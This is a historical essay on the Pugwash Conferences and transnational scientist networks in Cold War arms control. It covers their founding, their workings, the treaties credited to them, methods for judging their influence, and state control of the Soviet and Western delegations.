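# Pugwash and transnational scientist networks in Cold War arms control

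## The nuclear arms race and the founding of Pugwash

The Pugwash Conferences on Science and World Affairs, usually called Pugwash, are private international meetings where scientists and other specialists discuss weapons and war. The first took place in July 1957 in Pugwash, a fishing village in Nova Scotia, and they continue today. During the Cold War they gave American, Soviet and other scientists a regular place to talk about nuclear, chemical and biological weapons without speaking for their governments. Smaller groups formed alongside them, including the private Soviet-American Disarmament Study Group (SADS), which began in 1964. The Harvard biochemist Paul Doty led its American side.

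Participants and some historians credit these meetings with contributing to half a dozen arms treaties, and in 1995 Pugwash shared the Nobel Peace Prize with one of its founders, the physicist Joseph Rotblat. It is hard to say how much of that credit Pugwash deserves, partly because its organisers valued confidentiality and wrote down little of importance.

### The hydrogen bomb and fallout

The bombs that the United States dropped on Japan in 1945 drew their energy from fission, the splitting of heavy atomic nuclei. In a hydrogen bomb, a fission explosion heats and compresses forms of hydrogen until their nuclei fuse, which releases far more energy. Unlike fission bombs, hydrogen bombs have almost no practical limit on their explosive power. The United States first tested a hydrogen device in 1952. On 1 March 1954, in the Castle Bravo test at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific, it exploded a version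 small enough to deliver, with a yield about a thousand times that of the Hiroshima bomb.

Bravo also brought fallout to the world's attention. An explosion near the ground sucks up soil and coral, which mix with radioactive debris from the bomb. The heavier grains fall within hours, and the finest come down over months across the whole globe. Bravo's fallout landed on a Japanese fishing boat with a crew of 23. In London, Rotblat, who had left the wartime American bomb project early, studied reports of the radioactivity. Rotblat (2001) recalled in *The Early Days of Pugwash* his conclusion that the bomb had three stages. Fission set off fusion, which then caused a second, much larger round of fission. That last stage explained the enormous quantity of fallout, and American officials had tried to conceal it.

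### Deterrence, arms control and disarmament

Deterrence means preventing an attack by threatening to retaliate. The threat depends on the weapons that would survive an enemy's first strike, which strategists call a second-strike force. Bombers parked on a few airfields are easy to destroy, so missiles in submarines or buried concrete silos make a better second-strike force.

A hypothetical example shows why this mattered so much in later negotiations. If a country has 1,000 missiles and a surprise attack destroys 900, the remaining hundred are enough to devastate the attacker. But if the attacker has anti-ballistic missiles (ABM), interceptors meant to destroy incoming warheads, and they stop 90 of the hundred, only ten get through. In a crisis, a leader might persuade himself that ten is bearable. The other side, foreseeing this, builds more missiles. By this reasoning, even a purely defensive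 weapon can make war more likely. Strategic stability means that neither side gains by striking first (crisis stability) or by building more weapons (arms-race stability).

Disarmament removes weapons, while arms control leaves many in place but limits them to make war less likely or less destructive. In the early 1960s governments were trying for both. At the Eighteen-Nation Conference on Disarmament, which opened in Geneva in March 1962, delegates spent one session a week on treaties for comprehensive disarmament and another on partial measures, as the science writer John Maddox explained in the Pugwash newsletter (1964). Maddox saw no early solution to the problems of the comprehensive treaties but some hope for the partial measures. A favourite was the "bomber bonfire", under which the two sides would destroy twenty ageing American B-47s and twenty ageing Soviet Badgers a month.

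The founders of Pugwash wanted to abolish war as well as achieve disarmament. Oddly, the organisation became known for its work on arms control, a more limited goal.

### From the Russell-Einstein Manifesto to Nova Scotia

Rotblat met the philosopher Bertrand Russell in April 1954, when they discussed the Bikini test on BBC television, and afterwards told him about the three-stage bomb. On 23 December Russell gave a radio talk, "Man's Peril", on what a war with such weapons would do. According to McMaster University's *Remember your humanity, and forget the rest*, an account drawn from Russell's papers, he first thought that neutral states might appoint a commission of inquiry. He then settled on a declaration by a few eminent scientists whose politics differed. Albert Einstein agreed to sign. On 18 April 1955, on a flight from Rome to Paris, Russell heard the captain announce Einstein's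 death and assumed that the project was over, but he found Einstein's signed letter waiting at his hotel.

Eleven people signed *The Russell-Einstein Manifesto* (Russell and Einstein, 1955). Only one of them, the Polish physicist Leopold Infeld, lived in a communist country, though the French physicist Frédéric Joliot-Curie was an open member of the Communist Party. The manifesto includes three footnotes recording reservations about its wording. Joliot-Curie wanted mankind to renounce war "as a means of settling differences between States", wording that left room for revolutions. The American geneticist Hermann Muller wanted any renunciation of nuclear weapons to come with balanced cuts in all other arms, presumably with the size of the Soviet army in mind.

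The Russell-Einstein Manifesto warned that a war with hydrogen bombs might end the human race. It argued that a promise not to use them would not survive the outbreak of war, because each side would immediately start making bombs for fear that the other was doing so. It concluded that people must give up war itself, but that an agreement to abolish nuclear weapons would still be a useful first step because it would ease tension and reduce fear of a surprise attack. The signatories asked scientists to "assemble in conference" to weigh the danger. Russell read the text to a packed press conference at Caxton Hall, London, on 9 July 1955, with Rotblat in the chair to handle technical questions.

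The conference took two years to arrange. Jawaharlal Nehru, the Indian prime minister, offered to host it in New Delhi in December 1956. Invitations had already gone out when the Suez crisis and the Hungarian uprising led Russell to cancel. The organisers then accepted an earlier offer from Cyrus Eaton, a Canadian-American businessman, to pay for a meeting in Pugwash, the village where he was born. American members later broke with Eaton.

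Twenty-two participants from ten countries met there from 7 to 10 July 1957: seven Americans, three Soviets, three Japanese, two Britons, two Canadians, and one each from Australia, Austria, China, France and Poland. About 70 per cent were physicists. Rotblat thought it more likely than not that the meeting would break up in disagreement. Leo Szilard, a physicist who had worked on the bomb project, explained his own worry in *The First Pugwash*, an account drafted that August. If the Russians recited their government's public positions, the Americans would have little choice but to recite theirs, and the meeting would be useless. That did not happen. Szilard found the informal talks the most revealing part because a listener could respond with a frown or a smile without committing himself to anything.

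The participants divided into three committees and released their conclusions on 11 July (Pugwash, 1957). The committee on nuclear hazards judged the danger from tests so far to be small compared with natural dangers, but estimated that a general nuclear war would kill hundreds of millions of people outright. The committee on weapons control held that nations must eliminate war and "not merely" regulate it. But its members also thought limited agreements could matter a great deal, because trust would grow from small beginnings. The third committee, on scientists' responsibilities, named two duties, which were to inform the public and to help form national policy. The statement carries twenty names, which do not include Szilard or the Canadian physicist John Foster.

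Rotblat later attributed the harmony largely to scientific training, which teaches people to appraise a problem without prejudice, and to trust among physicists who knew one another's work. In *The Pugwash Conferences on Science and World Affairs*, the historians Kraft and Sachse (2020) call the idea that scientists could set aside national loyalties a myth, though an indispensable one, because it gave people on both sides a reason to come and to keep coming. They write that participants constantly postured along bloc lines at the meetings. The 1957 statement supports their view, since its signatories conceded that scientists' political opinions were as diverse as anyone else's and claimed special competence only on technical matters.

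### Three aims and a declaration

Nobody at the first meeting had planned a second, and the participants had not agreed on what further meetings should be for. Rotblat and Eugene Rabinowitch, the American biophysicist who edited the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, put three options to British and American colleagues: large meetings to issue resolutions to the world, smaller ones to help scientists clarify their own thinking, and still smaller ones to take up immediate political problems and try to influence governments. Few of those who replied wanted the large public meetings, and the rest were split about equally between the other two options.

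The Continuing Committee, which the participants had chosen to organise further conferences, argued for two days in London in December 1957 about what those conferences should do. Szilard, who attended as a guest, pressed for meetings that would influence governments, while Rabinowitch pressed for meetings of scientists among themselves. The committee decided to alternate the two and to hold public meetings only rarely. From then on, Pugwash aimed to influence governments, to link scientists across the blocs and, as a much lower priority, to educate the public.

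The best-known public event came in September 1958. Seventy participants from twenty countries met at Kitzbühel, Austria, for the third conference and agreed on a statement of principles, the Vienna Declaration. They then went to Vienna, where nearly 10,000 people heard Russell and nine others speak. The following March, Russell (1959) sent the text to many thousands of scientists with a questionnaire asking if they approved, and thousands endorsed it.

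Much of the Declaration concerns scientists' duty to educate and to cooperate across borders, but its most useful pages deal with verification, or checking that each party is keeping an agreement. The participants ranked three possible agreements by how hard they would be to check. A test ban would be the easiest, since experts from East and West had just agreed in Geneva that a network of detecting stations could monitor one. A halt to nuclear weapons production would be harder, and accounting for existing weapons would be hardest. The participants thought a fully reliable check on far-reaching nuclear disarmament "extremely difficult, perhaps impossible". They added that nobody could destroy the knowledge of how to make the weapons, and that a major industrial power at war could begin accumulating them again in under a year.

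This ranking probably explains much of what followed. People who wanted to abolish war had concluded, on technical grounds, that a test ban was the place to start. In 1957 the participants had thought the hazard from tests was small. By 1958, after a United Nations scientific committee had reported, they held that tests would claim a significant number of victims through leukaemia and bone cancer. They acknowledged that this estimate assumed harm from even the smallest dose of radiation, which not all experts accepted, but recommended acting on that pessimistic assumption until more was known.

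### How the conferences worked

Pugwash had no constitution and no members. Anyone who had attended a conference could call himself a "Pugwashite", but one invitation did not guarantee another. The Continuing Committee chose the place, the programme and the guests, often on a quiet recommendation from someone already involved. The committee began with five members: Russell, Rotblat and the physicist Cecil Powell from Britain, Rabinowitch from the United States and the physicist Dmitri Skobeltsyn from the Soviet Union. It grew to nine in 1958, and from 1962 it reserved seats for eastern Europe, western Europe and Asia. Kraft and Sachse describe a small, close circle that worked by letter, telephone and conversations on planes and trains. The committee's surviving minutes are often little more than lists of agenda items.

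Rotblat was secretary general from 1959 to 1973, and no one had more influence on the organisation in those years. He ran the central office from London, edited the newsletter and travelled to help national groups start up. By his own account, he also guarded Pugwash's reputation against both sides. He recalled four decades later that in 1960 Alexander Topchiev, who led the Soviet group, asked the committee to send delegates to a disarmament congress in Moscow. Rotblat opposed the idea as propaganda that would discredit Pugwash in the West, and won. In his telling, Topchiev then took him aside and thanked him.

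A typical conference lasted three to five days in a good hotel. Participants came as individuals and circulated their papers in advance. They spoke under the Chatham House rule, which lets people use what they hear but forbids them to say who said it. The organisers set aside small rooms for impromptu talks and arranged concerts, picnics and walks. Working groups became routine in 1961. The 1964 conference at Karlovy Vary in Czechoslovakia had five, and a Soviet, a Swede and an American convened the one on arms limitation. Journalists did not attend, but the Continuing Committee published a statement afterwards. Outsiders could learn from it what the meeting as a whole had agreed to make public, but very little about how participants had reached agreement.

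Two kinds of more specialised meeting began in 1964. The Karlovy Vary conference called for a study group on biological warfare, which met in Trieste and reported to the next conference, in Venice (Pugwash 1965). SADS held its first meeting near Boston that June. It lasted twelve days, much longer than a Pugwash conference, and dealt mainly with technological problems.

The number of national groups also grew, from ten in 1962 to more than thirty in 1972. Each sent the committee money and an annual report, but they otherwise had little in common. In 1964 the Czechoslovak committee had 19 members, and the head of the Academy of Sciences chaired it. The Melbourne group had 80 members, who paid ten shillings a year and studied attitudes to war.

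Attendance at the main conferences rose unevenly. The seventy participants at Kitzbühel advised the committee to keep later meetings smaller. Dubrovnik had 64 participants in 1963 (Pugwash, 1963), and Venice had 77 in 1965. By 1977, when Pugwash marked its twentieth anniversary in Munich, the number had reached 223, from 47 countries. A meeting that large was poorly suited to the exchange of frowns and smiles that Szilard had valued, and the more candid work moved to the small workshops.

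### Track II dialogue and back channels

Such meetings can serve governments as Track II dialogue or as a back channel. Track II dialogue is unofficial discussion of policy between people from rival states who do not represent their governments. The term dates from the early 1980s, so historians who apply it to the Pugwash of the 1950s do so retrospectively. When officials take part in a private capacity, diplomats call it Track 1.5. A back channel is an unofficial or secret route for messages between governments outside normal diplomacy. The American editor Norman Cousins provided one between October 1962 and August 1963, when he carried messages between President Kennedy and the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev.

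Track II participants speak for themselves and have an effect only if someone in power later listens, whereas a back channel carries a government's message. One conference could serve both purposes, sometimes through the same person in the same afternoon, which makes the record hard to interpret. Washington and London had suspected the conferences of serving Soviet propaganda, but Kraft and Sachse date a change in Western attitudes to about 1960, when Pugwash met in Moscow. The two governments began to see the conferences as useful, and the guests came to include men close to power, such as Jerome Wiesner, who became Kennedy's science adviser, and Henry Kissinger. Such men could take ideas from a conference to a president, and could equally have taken them from a president to a conference.

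### The agreements credited to Pugwash

Claims about the results vary in strength. Pugwash's own history, which appears in the Nobel Prize's *Pugwash Conferences on Science and World Affairs*, is fairly restrained and speaks of "useful background roles" in preparing treaties. McMaster University credits Pugwash with a "crucial role" in the negotiation of the 1963 test ban. Kraft, Nehring and Sachse (2018), in *The Pugwash Conferences and the Global Cold War*, think that it arguably changed the climate of opinion in which governments made policy, and that it may have influenced policy directly. They cite tributes from Kissinger and Mikhail Gorbachev, which are evidence of esteem more than of effect. The agreements on Pugwash's own list are these, and in each case its contribution is a claim that still needs testing:

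- **1963:** the Partial Test Ban Treaty, which prohibited nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water.
- **1968:** the Non-Proliferation Treaty, meant to stop the spread of nuclear weapons to further states.
- **1972:** the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty and the other SALT I accords, which limited American and Soviet missile defences and long-range missiles.
- **1972:** the Biological Weapons Convention, which banned the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons.
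- **1987:** the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, under which Gorbachev and President Reagan agreed to eliminate a whole class of land-based missiles.
- **1993:** the Chemical Weapons Convention, which banned chemical weapons and provided for inspections.

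## How one could tell whether scientists changed state policy

For nearly every treaty on Pugwash's list, scientists had met for years to discuss the subject before governments signed. The same pattern would appear even if the meetings had no effect, because scientists naturally met to discuss weapons that governments were already arguing about. Historians therefore need to estimate counterfactual influence, the difference an activity made compared with what would have happened without it. They cannot observe the 1960s without Pugwash, so they have to infer that difference from theory and incomplete records.

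### Haas's definition of an epistemic community

The best-known theory of expert influence comes from a 1992 special issue of the journal *International Organization*. Peter Haas (1992), in the issue's *Introduction*, used the term "epistemic community" for a network of recognised experts on a subject that matters to policy. They may come from several professions, but they share four things:

- principled beliefs about what is good for people
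- beliefs about cause and effect in their field
- standards for deciding what counts as knowledge
- a policy project that they want governments to adopt.

The definition excludes many experts. Weapons designers in two countries might agree on the physics and on what counts as proof without wanting a treaty. Peace campaigners might share values and a project but not a standard of evidence.

According to this theory, experts matter most when leaders face a technical problem and are unsure what to do. Haas argues that leaders' idea of their country's interests can then depend on how specialists describe the problem. For example, a president who believes that a missile shield will save cities will want something different from a negotiation if his advisers persuade him that the shield will only make the enemy build more missiles.

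### Adler's argument about the ABM Treaty

In the same issue, Emanuel Adler's *The emergence of cooperation* (1992) applied the theory to nuclear arms control. Nobody had fought a war in which both sides had nuclear weapons, so leaders could not learn from experience how one might start or how to prevent it. They relied on theories and models from specialists.

The specialists in Adler's account were American. They included economists at the RAND Corporation, a research institute that worked for the Air Force, and physicists who had served in wartime laboratories or on military study projects. One of the specialists was Jerome Wiesner, later Kennedy's science adviser, who had been staff director of the Gaither study, which reported to President Eisenhower in 1957 on defence against nuclear attack. In a passage Adler quotes, Wiesner recalled that the study's conclusions convinced him that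 no defence could really protect the American people in a global nuclear war, and that as long as the Soviet Union tried to match the American effort, both countries would suffer terribly however much they spent.

The American government then selected the arms controllers' ideas as its basis for negotiating with Moscow. It could instead have followed some strategists who thought that a country could fight and win a nuclear war, or groups that wanted to abolish nuclear weapons. The ideas later spread to the Soviet Union, and in 1972 the two governments wrote them into the ABM Treaty. Adler calls this an evolutionary process, in which governments select ideas, retain them and pass them on. He contrasts it with structural realism, which explains what states do mainly by the distribution of power among them.

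Adler stresses a national community because he thinks the order of events matters. Other scholars had mostly studied experts who formed a community across borders and then tried to persuade several governments at once. In this case, he argues, a group inside one country developed the theory and won over its own government before the theory became the basis for an international agreement. Pugwash therefore has a real but secondary role in his account. Kraft and Sachse note that Adler, borrowing a metaphor from the political scientist John Ruggie, described it as a "switchboard" through which people made and maintained connections.

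If Adler is right, the case against missile defence should appear in American papers before Soviet ones, and Soviet officials should adopt it only after contact with Americans. But Soviet physicists could have done the same calculations themselves, so agreement between the two sides is weak evidence that the idea travelled. A Soviet memorandum that repeated an American author's unusual example or mistake would be stronger evidence.

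*Article Review Forum No. 852* (Evangelista, Clavarino and colleagues, 2019), a set of reviews of recent research on Pugwash, offers some support for Adler here. Matthew Evangelista, a political scientist who has worked in the Soviet archives, writes that even the Soviet participants in Pugwash did not at first accept the logic of deterrence behind limits on missile defence, and that their American colleagues had to work hard to persuade them.

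### Whether Pugwash was an epistemic community

Kraft and colleagues doubt that Pugwash fits Haas's definition. They see it as a set of loose ties among people with similar training and values, and they think it looked more like an international non-governmental organisation than a network with common assumptions. The disagreements inside Pugwash support this view. In the 1960s the American and Soviet delegates took nuclear deterrence as the starting point for discussion, while many Japanese participants rejected it. The historian John Krige recounts in the review forum that some of them saw relying on nuclear weapons to prevent war as close to a betrayal of the Russell-Einstein Manifesto. The two groups therefore did not share a policy project, and arguably did not share the same principles either.

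Two years later Kraft and Sachse softened this verdict. They still found that Pugwash did not straightforwardly fit Haas's concept, but described it as partly an epistemic community in the broader sense used in *Re-thinking Epistemic Communities Twenty Years Later* (Cross 2013). Cross defines such communities simply as professional networks with authoritative expertise relevant to policy, and criticizes researchers for focusing too narrowly on groups of scientists, and mostly on single cases.

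Pugwash clearly qualifies as an epistemic community under the broader definition, but so do many networks whose members want quite different things, so we learn little from the label about what Pugwash was trying to get governments to do. Haas's stricter definition probably suits a small group such as SADS better than a conference of two hundred people.

### Four things a dialogue might do

Much of the disagreement about Pugwash's influence arises because people mean different kinds of influence. In one kind, dialogue creates an idea that neither side had before. The historian Kai-Henrik Barth credits Pugwash with generating new ideas that shaped foreign policy, especially on the test ban and the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Dated papers showing that such an idea first appeared at or just after a meeting would support his claim.

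A network of scientists can also carry an existing idea from one country to another, as the switchboard Adler describes did. Rotblat seems to have meant something like this in 1967, when he called Pugwash an unofficial channel through which "ideas could be ventilated before they were taken up officially". The phrase doesn't specify whose ideas they were. A government could have a scientist raise a proposal at Pugwash to try it out without committing itself.

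Trust is harder to observe. Kraft and Sachse note that many of the founders were about the same age and had made their careers in physics in the 1930s, and that a few became friends across the blocs. Rotblat and Eugene Rabinowitch were both close to Alexander Topchiev, who led the Soviet group. Friendship doesn't change policy by itself, but trust can be observed when someone takes a risk because of it, such as admitting a foreign colleague to a closed site.

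Finally, a participant may act as a back channel by passing a message. This requires no new idea or persuasion and little trust. It is the easiest of the four to verify because diplomats tend to record the messages they receive. But passing a message successfully is not evidence that the same conference changed anyone's thinking about missiles.

### From a meeting to a decision

To show that a dialogue changed a policy by changing people's thinking, a historian has to establish five links.

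| Link | What would support it | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Contact | Attendance lists, letters, travel records | The two people may never have discussed the subject |
| Changed minds | A participant's private papers from before and after | He may have been polite, or have held the view already |
| Access to leaders | Dated memoranda, appointment diaries | The leader may not have read the memorandum |
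| Changed decision | Drafts or minutes in which the position shifts after the advice arrives | The leader may have decided already and welcomed a supporting argument |
| No other sufficient cause | Comparison with other pressures and with similar decisions | The cause with the best records may get all the credit |

The whole chain is much less certain than any one link. If each link has an 80 per cent chance of holding, given that the earlier ones hold, the chance that all five hold is only about a third. The early links are also the easiest to document, so a historian can write a detailed and accurate account of a friendship between two physicists without showing whether it affected the decision.

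Krige's review has a good example of a competing cause. The US State Department's short history of the 1963 test ban links the treaty's origins to growing public attention to fallout, and voters can worry about fallout without scientists meeting privately. For the 1980s, a speaker in Peace Magazine's *The impact of Pugwash* contrasts Pugwash, which tried to influence official negotiators, with Randall Forsberg, the founder of the Nuclear Freeze movement, who had an enormous impact on the American public. If public pressure alone would have produced the same agreement, the scientists made no difference to whether it happened, though they may still have brought it forward by a year or improved its terms.

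Governments can also influence the scientists. Lodovica Clavarino, another of the reviewers, draws this lesson from China, whose government used its delegates to try to influence the other participants. Krige thinks Western delegates were less independent than their reputation suggests. In his view, it made no difference whether Wiesner attended privately or officially, because he could be relied on to present the prevailing views in Washington. Soviet scientists often had better access to their leaders than Western scientists had to theirs, which Evangelista attributes to differences in domestic political structure.

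Kraft and Sachse suggest that historians should worry less about influence, and that Pugwash's long life might instead serve as a rough measure of its usefulness. That seems too generous. A conference can last for decades because it is cheap and enjoyable, or because intelligence services want to know what foreign physicists are saying.

### Process tracing, with an invented example

Process tracing tests a causal claim by checking each step between the supposed cause and the outcome against the record. The researcher first works out what the record should contain if the claim is true, and what it should contain if another explanation is true. Only evidence that fits one explanation better than the other is useful.

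Some evidence can disprove a claim but barely support it. Suppose a Soviet physicist is said to have changed a minister's mind in March. If he spent all of March in hospital and wrote to nobody, the story is wrong. If he was in Moscow, the story could be true, but so could hundreds of others. Other evidence would be so unlikely to exist if the claim were false that a single piece strongly supports it.

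Bayes' rule calculates how much evidence should change the odds of a claim. It multiplies the odds one gave the claim beforehand by a likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the evidence if the claim is true divided by its probability if the claim is false. All the numbers that follow are invented.

Suppose that people credit 100 decisions to scientists' dialogues, and that the dialogue made the difference in 20 of them. A historian studying one of the 100 finds a letter in which a scientist, just back from a conference, urges his ministry to adopt the policy it later adopted. Suppose also that such a letter exists in 12 of the 20 genuine cases and in 24 of the other 80, since travelling scientists had to report to someone and liked to make recommendations. Of the 36 cases with a letter, 12 are genuine, so the historian should raise the probability that the dialogue made the difference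 from 20 per cent to 33 per cent. The letter is twice as likely to exist in a genuine case as in any other, so finding it doubles the odds from 1:4 to 1:2.

Suppose that of 100 claims that a scientist changed state policy, 20 are true. Cabinet minutes in which a minister cites the scientist's argument and drops his objection might exist for 6 of those 20 claims and only 2 of the other 80. Finding such minutes would alone raise the probability that a claim is true from 20 per cent to 75. Searching for them and finding none would lower it only to about 15 per cent, because most of the true claims have no such minutes either. A gap in the archive is therefore only weak evidence against a claim.

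A second letter as good as the first would bring the probability to 50 per cent if it were independent. Two memoirs that repeat the same dinner-table story count as one piece of evidence.

### The sources and their biases

*Pugwash literature review* (2019), by the historian Paul Rubinson, identifies three obstacles to studying the conferences: the meetings were private, the organisation was complicated, and it left no institutional archive. Historians rely heavily on Rotblat's papers, now in Cambridge. Rotblat also wrote many of the histories, and in Italy most of the literature is by Francesco Calogero, a later secretary general. These insiders are probably reliable on who came and what they discussed, but they are much less reliable on the meetings' results because they could rarely observe them and had strong reasons to hope for them.

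Rubinson's review cites people closely involved in negotiating the 1963 and 1972 treaties who directly credited Pugwash, according to Karnofsky (2019) in *History of Philanthropy Literature Review*, written for Open Philanthropy, which funded Rubinson's work. Karnofsky says Rubinson also reports that Gorbachev told Rotblat that Pugwash scientists were crucial in shaping his views against nuclear weapons. Karnofsky found the case for influence fairly strong, but noted that a literature review is not a detailed case study.

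Negotiators' testimony is useful because they were in the room, but they usually gave it after the treaty had become a success, when they had nothing to lose by sharing the credit. Gorbachev was talking to the founder of Pugwash, and might have said much the same out of courtesy, whatever had influenced him. The names that go with his remark, those of the advisers Georgii Arbatov and Yevgeny Velikhov, are more useful because a historian can look for what the two men wrote at the time. Interviews have the same weakness as memoirs, though an interviewer can ask about dates.

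The need for money may also have biased the record. The American Pugwash group estimated in 1963 that it needed $50,000 a year, but its income for 1964 was $21,000. An organisation that is always looking for donors has a motive to describe its work as important. Karnofsky saw Pugwash as a possible bargain for its funders because the sums were so small that even a modest effect on a treaty would have justified them. The low cost is a good reason to fund such meetings, but it does not make it more likely that they had that effect.

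Government files are better evidence because officials wrote them at the time and for one another. But many Western files on nuclear policy are still secret, and Pugwash's organisers put little on paper, partly because they feared spies. The Soviet record is only partly open. Evangelista used the archives of the Academy of Sciences, the Communist Party's Central Committee and the Foreign Ministry in Moscow.

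He found one document in the Academy's archive particularly valuable, a draft report on the first fifteen years of Pugwash by Mikhail Millionshchikov, who headed the Soviet group. It dates from September 1972, four months after the ABM Treaty was signed, when Millionshchikov was trying to persuade the government to keep supporting the group's work. Because Millionshchikov would have claimed successes whether or not there were any, the report is better evidence of which successes he thought the government would value than of what the group achieved.

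## What archives show about state control of the delegations

Millionshchikov's 1972 report is one of many that Soviet delegation leaders wrote for their superiors. Lüscher (2020), in *Party, Peers, Publicity*, used earlier documents of this kind to reconstruct how the Soviet state managed its Pugwash group up to 1960. They show that the state supervised the group far more closely than Western participants could see, but left it some discretion. There is less archival evidence of direct control by Western governments, but they too influenced who could attend and who could afford to.

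### How Moscow chose and briefed its scientists

The Communist Party was involved before Pugwash was founded. In 1955 Russell sent a draft of his manifesto to seventeen possible signatories, only one of whom, the physicist Dmitri Skobeltsyn, was in the Soviet Union. The Presidium of the Central Committee, the party's ruling body, approved his cautious reply, in which he asked for a meeting to edit the text. The meeting never took place, which may explain why no Soviet scientist signed.

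The Presidium also approved the delegation to Nova Scotia in 1957. Alexander Topchiev led it, and its members included Skobeltsyn and the biophysicist Aleksandr Kuzin. All three belonged to the Academy of Sciences, the state body that ran Soviet research. The fourth man, Vladimir Pavlichenko, was officially Topchiev's interpreter and aide, but he also monitored the meeting for the KGB, the Soviet security service.

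Topchiev was a chemist who had joined the party in 1932 and become a vice-president of the Academy. He was a go-between for the Academy's leaders and the party's, and sometimes reported directly to Khrushchev. He was also careful. He met Russell in the Welsh village of Chirk in October 1956, two days after the Hungarian uprising began, and Russell asked what he thought of it. According to his own notes, Topchiev replied that he could hardly give a correct account because he had no Soviet newspapers and the English ones contradicted each other.

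Before each conference, the Academy gave the delegates written instructions in line with party policy. The instructions for the second conference, at Lac Beauport in Quebec in 1958, were twelve pages long. The delegates had to open with a statement presenting Sputnik, the satellite launched the previous October, as the start of an era in which mankind must choose between coexistence and nuclear war. They had to blame nuclear weapons for the dangers of radiation and maintain that civil nuclear plants posed none. At Kitzbühel, later that year, the Academy wanted them to get the participants to condemn American and British actions in the Middle East. For Baden, near Vienna, in 1959, it told them to demand a permanent end to all nuclear tests and to rebut Western "unjustified objections" about verification.

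Instructions are good evidence of what Moscow wanted from a conference, but not of what it got. The Vienna Declaration, for example, does not condemn Britain or the United States. Topchiev nevertheless reported to the Academy that the Soviet view had prevailed in the drafting, despite forceful opposition.

The party used Pugwash more successfully at home. After the first conference, the foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, proposed exploiting the growing movement of scientists against nuclear tests. On 2 August 1957 the Central Committee ordered extensive press coverage and a mass meeting. By 13 August organisers had collected signatures from 198 scientists supporting the government's latest proposal, which was to halt testing but without inspections. On 6 September more than 2,000 scientists and scholars gathered in Moscow, where the Nobel laureate Nikolai Semenov said they were happy to find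 that the government shared their point of view.

### Lüscher's account of divided loyalties

Lüscher argues that the delegates had at least two loyalties, one to the party and state and the other to scientists abroad, and that they had to satisfy both to keep travelling. In his report on the 1957 meeting, for example, Topchiev wrote that there had been fierce political disagreements, especially with the Americans, but that scientists of differing convictions could find a "common language". He thus assured his superiors that he had conceded nothing and gave them a reason to send him again.

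Since Topchiev had a motive to exaggerate the quarrels, his report does not disprove Rotblat's memory of a harmonious meeting. Official statements tended to understate disagreement. After the Moscow conference of 1960, the participants announced that their discussions had been "cordial and constructive", but the Soviet delegation reported to its superiors that the Americans had argued from the beginning and that Paul Doty had repeatedly provoked disputes.

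Topchiev's handling of a paper by Leo Szilard is better evidence of independence, because he had little to gain from it. In September 1959 Szilard sent the paper to Khrushchev through Topchiev. It supported a stable balance of terror, contrary to the official Soviet policy of complete disarmament. Topchiev told the Central Committee that Szilard was in effect proposing a "cynical price list of cities" that each side might destroy. But he passed the paper on, and advised against printing it in the Soviet press because the editors would have to attack it, which would offend a useful colleague. Khrushchev did not answer Szilard's letter.

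An earlier proposal by Szilard got further. At Lac Beauport he suggested that ten to fifteen American and Soviet scientists meet unofficially to discuss disarmament. Topchiev won the support of Igor Kurchatov, the scientific head of the Soviet atomic programme, and Efim Slavsky, the minister in charge of it. In June 1958 they put the idea to Khrushchev, and on 17 June the Presidium told them to go ahead with planning. The visit did not happen that year, but American and Soviet scientists met privately in Moscow after the 1960 conference, and SADS grew out of that meeting.

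This is a rare case in which a historian can trace an idea from a conversation at Pugwash to a decision by the Soviet leadership. The leaders decided only to let scientists hold another meeting, which shows that Topchiev could get them to listen, but not that any of them had changed his mind about weapons.

### American investigators and Western officials

The US government mainly worried that the scientists might be working for the Soviets. In 1961 Senator Thomas Dodd issued a Senate Internal Security Subcommittee staff report on the conferences. He denounced them as "communist conclaves" and the American participants as unwitting dupes of the Soviets. The FBI had long kept files on some of the scientists, including Szilard and the chemist Linus Pauling. *American Scientists in "Communist Conclaves"* (Rubinson 2020) traces this suspicion to the purges of left-leaning scientists from government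 service in the late 1940s and early 1950s.

The group as a whole was hardly left-leaning, although Pauling, Russell and the businessman Cyrus Eaton were. Doty and Jerome Wiesner had links to the President's Science Advisory Committee, which Eisenhower had set up in 1957 partly to counter enthusiasts for nuclear weapons such as the physicist Edward Teller. The two men argued for arms control mainly on technical grounds. The fiercest anti-communists, however, considered it disloyal even to talk to Soviet scientists.

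Dodd's report did little damage at first, because Kennedy had just taken office and was willing to listen to scientists like those in Pugwash. Rubinson writes that the accusations later encouraged Lyndon Johnson to cut the government's connections with the Pugwash scientists, whose influence on policy then declined. The American group spent much more time discussing the opposite charge, popular on the European left, that it was a puppet of the Central Intelligence Agency. Rubinson considers both charges false. The CIA charge was perhaps more dangerous to Pugwash itself, because the meetings depended on foreign scientists believing that the Americans spoke for themselves.

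In Britain, too, the organisers worked hard to appear respectable. The physicist Eric Burhop, who had helped arrange the first conference, stepped back because he feared his left-wing commitments would harm its reputation. The leadership avoided the word "peace", which many in the West associated with Soviet propaganda. According to Kraft and Sachse, senior British and American members also tried to invite scientists from across the political spectrum, including some with ties to government.

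As Western governments took more interest in Pugwash after 1960, other guests with official ties attended besides Wiesner and Kissinger. The British guests included Solly Zuckerman, the Ministry of Defence's chief scientific adviser, and John Cockcroft, who had directed the country's main atomic research laboratory. The Americans included Walt Rostow, an adviser to Kennedy and Johnson. Kraft and Sachse find that suspicion persisted alongside the new interest, so these guests' attendance does not show that the British and American governments trusted Pugwash.

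### The German question

Under the Hallstein Doctrine, West Germany refused to recognise East Germany and tried to isolate it abroad. NATO countries did not accept East German passports, so an East German scientist invited to London or Vermont needed a substitute document, issued by a Western allied office in Berlin, that gave his nationality as "presumed German". Kraft (2020), in *Confronting the German Problem*, found that by the end of the tenth conference, in London in 1962, East Germans had attended two conferences and West Germans eight.

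The travel office refused to let the East Germans go to London. Max Steenbeck, a physicist who had already written a paper for the conference, was among those kept away. His protests, and those of the chemist Günther Rienäcker, reached Rotblat and two West German physicists, Gerd Burkhardt and Werner Kliefoth. Kliefoth told Rotblat that the Germans could not take the initiative and suggested that others arrange a meeting on neutral ground. In March 1963 sixteen scientists from twelve countries met in Geneva, where Burkhardt, Kliefoth and Steenbeck were able to talk privately. The group also asked the Continuing Committee to choose places that everyone could reach, and most of the next few conferences took place in eastern Europe or in neutral and non-aligned countries.

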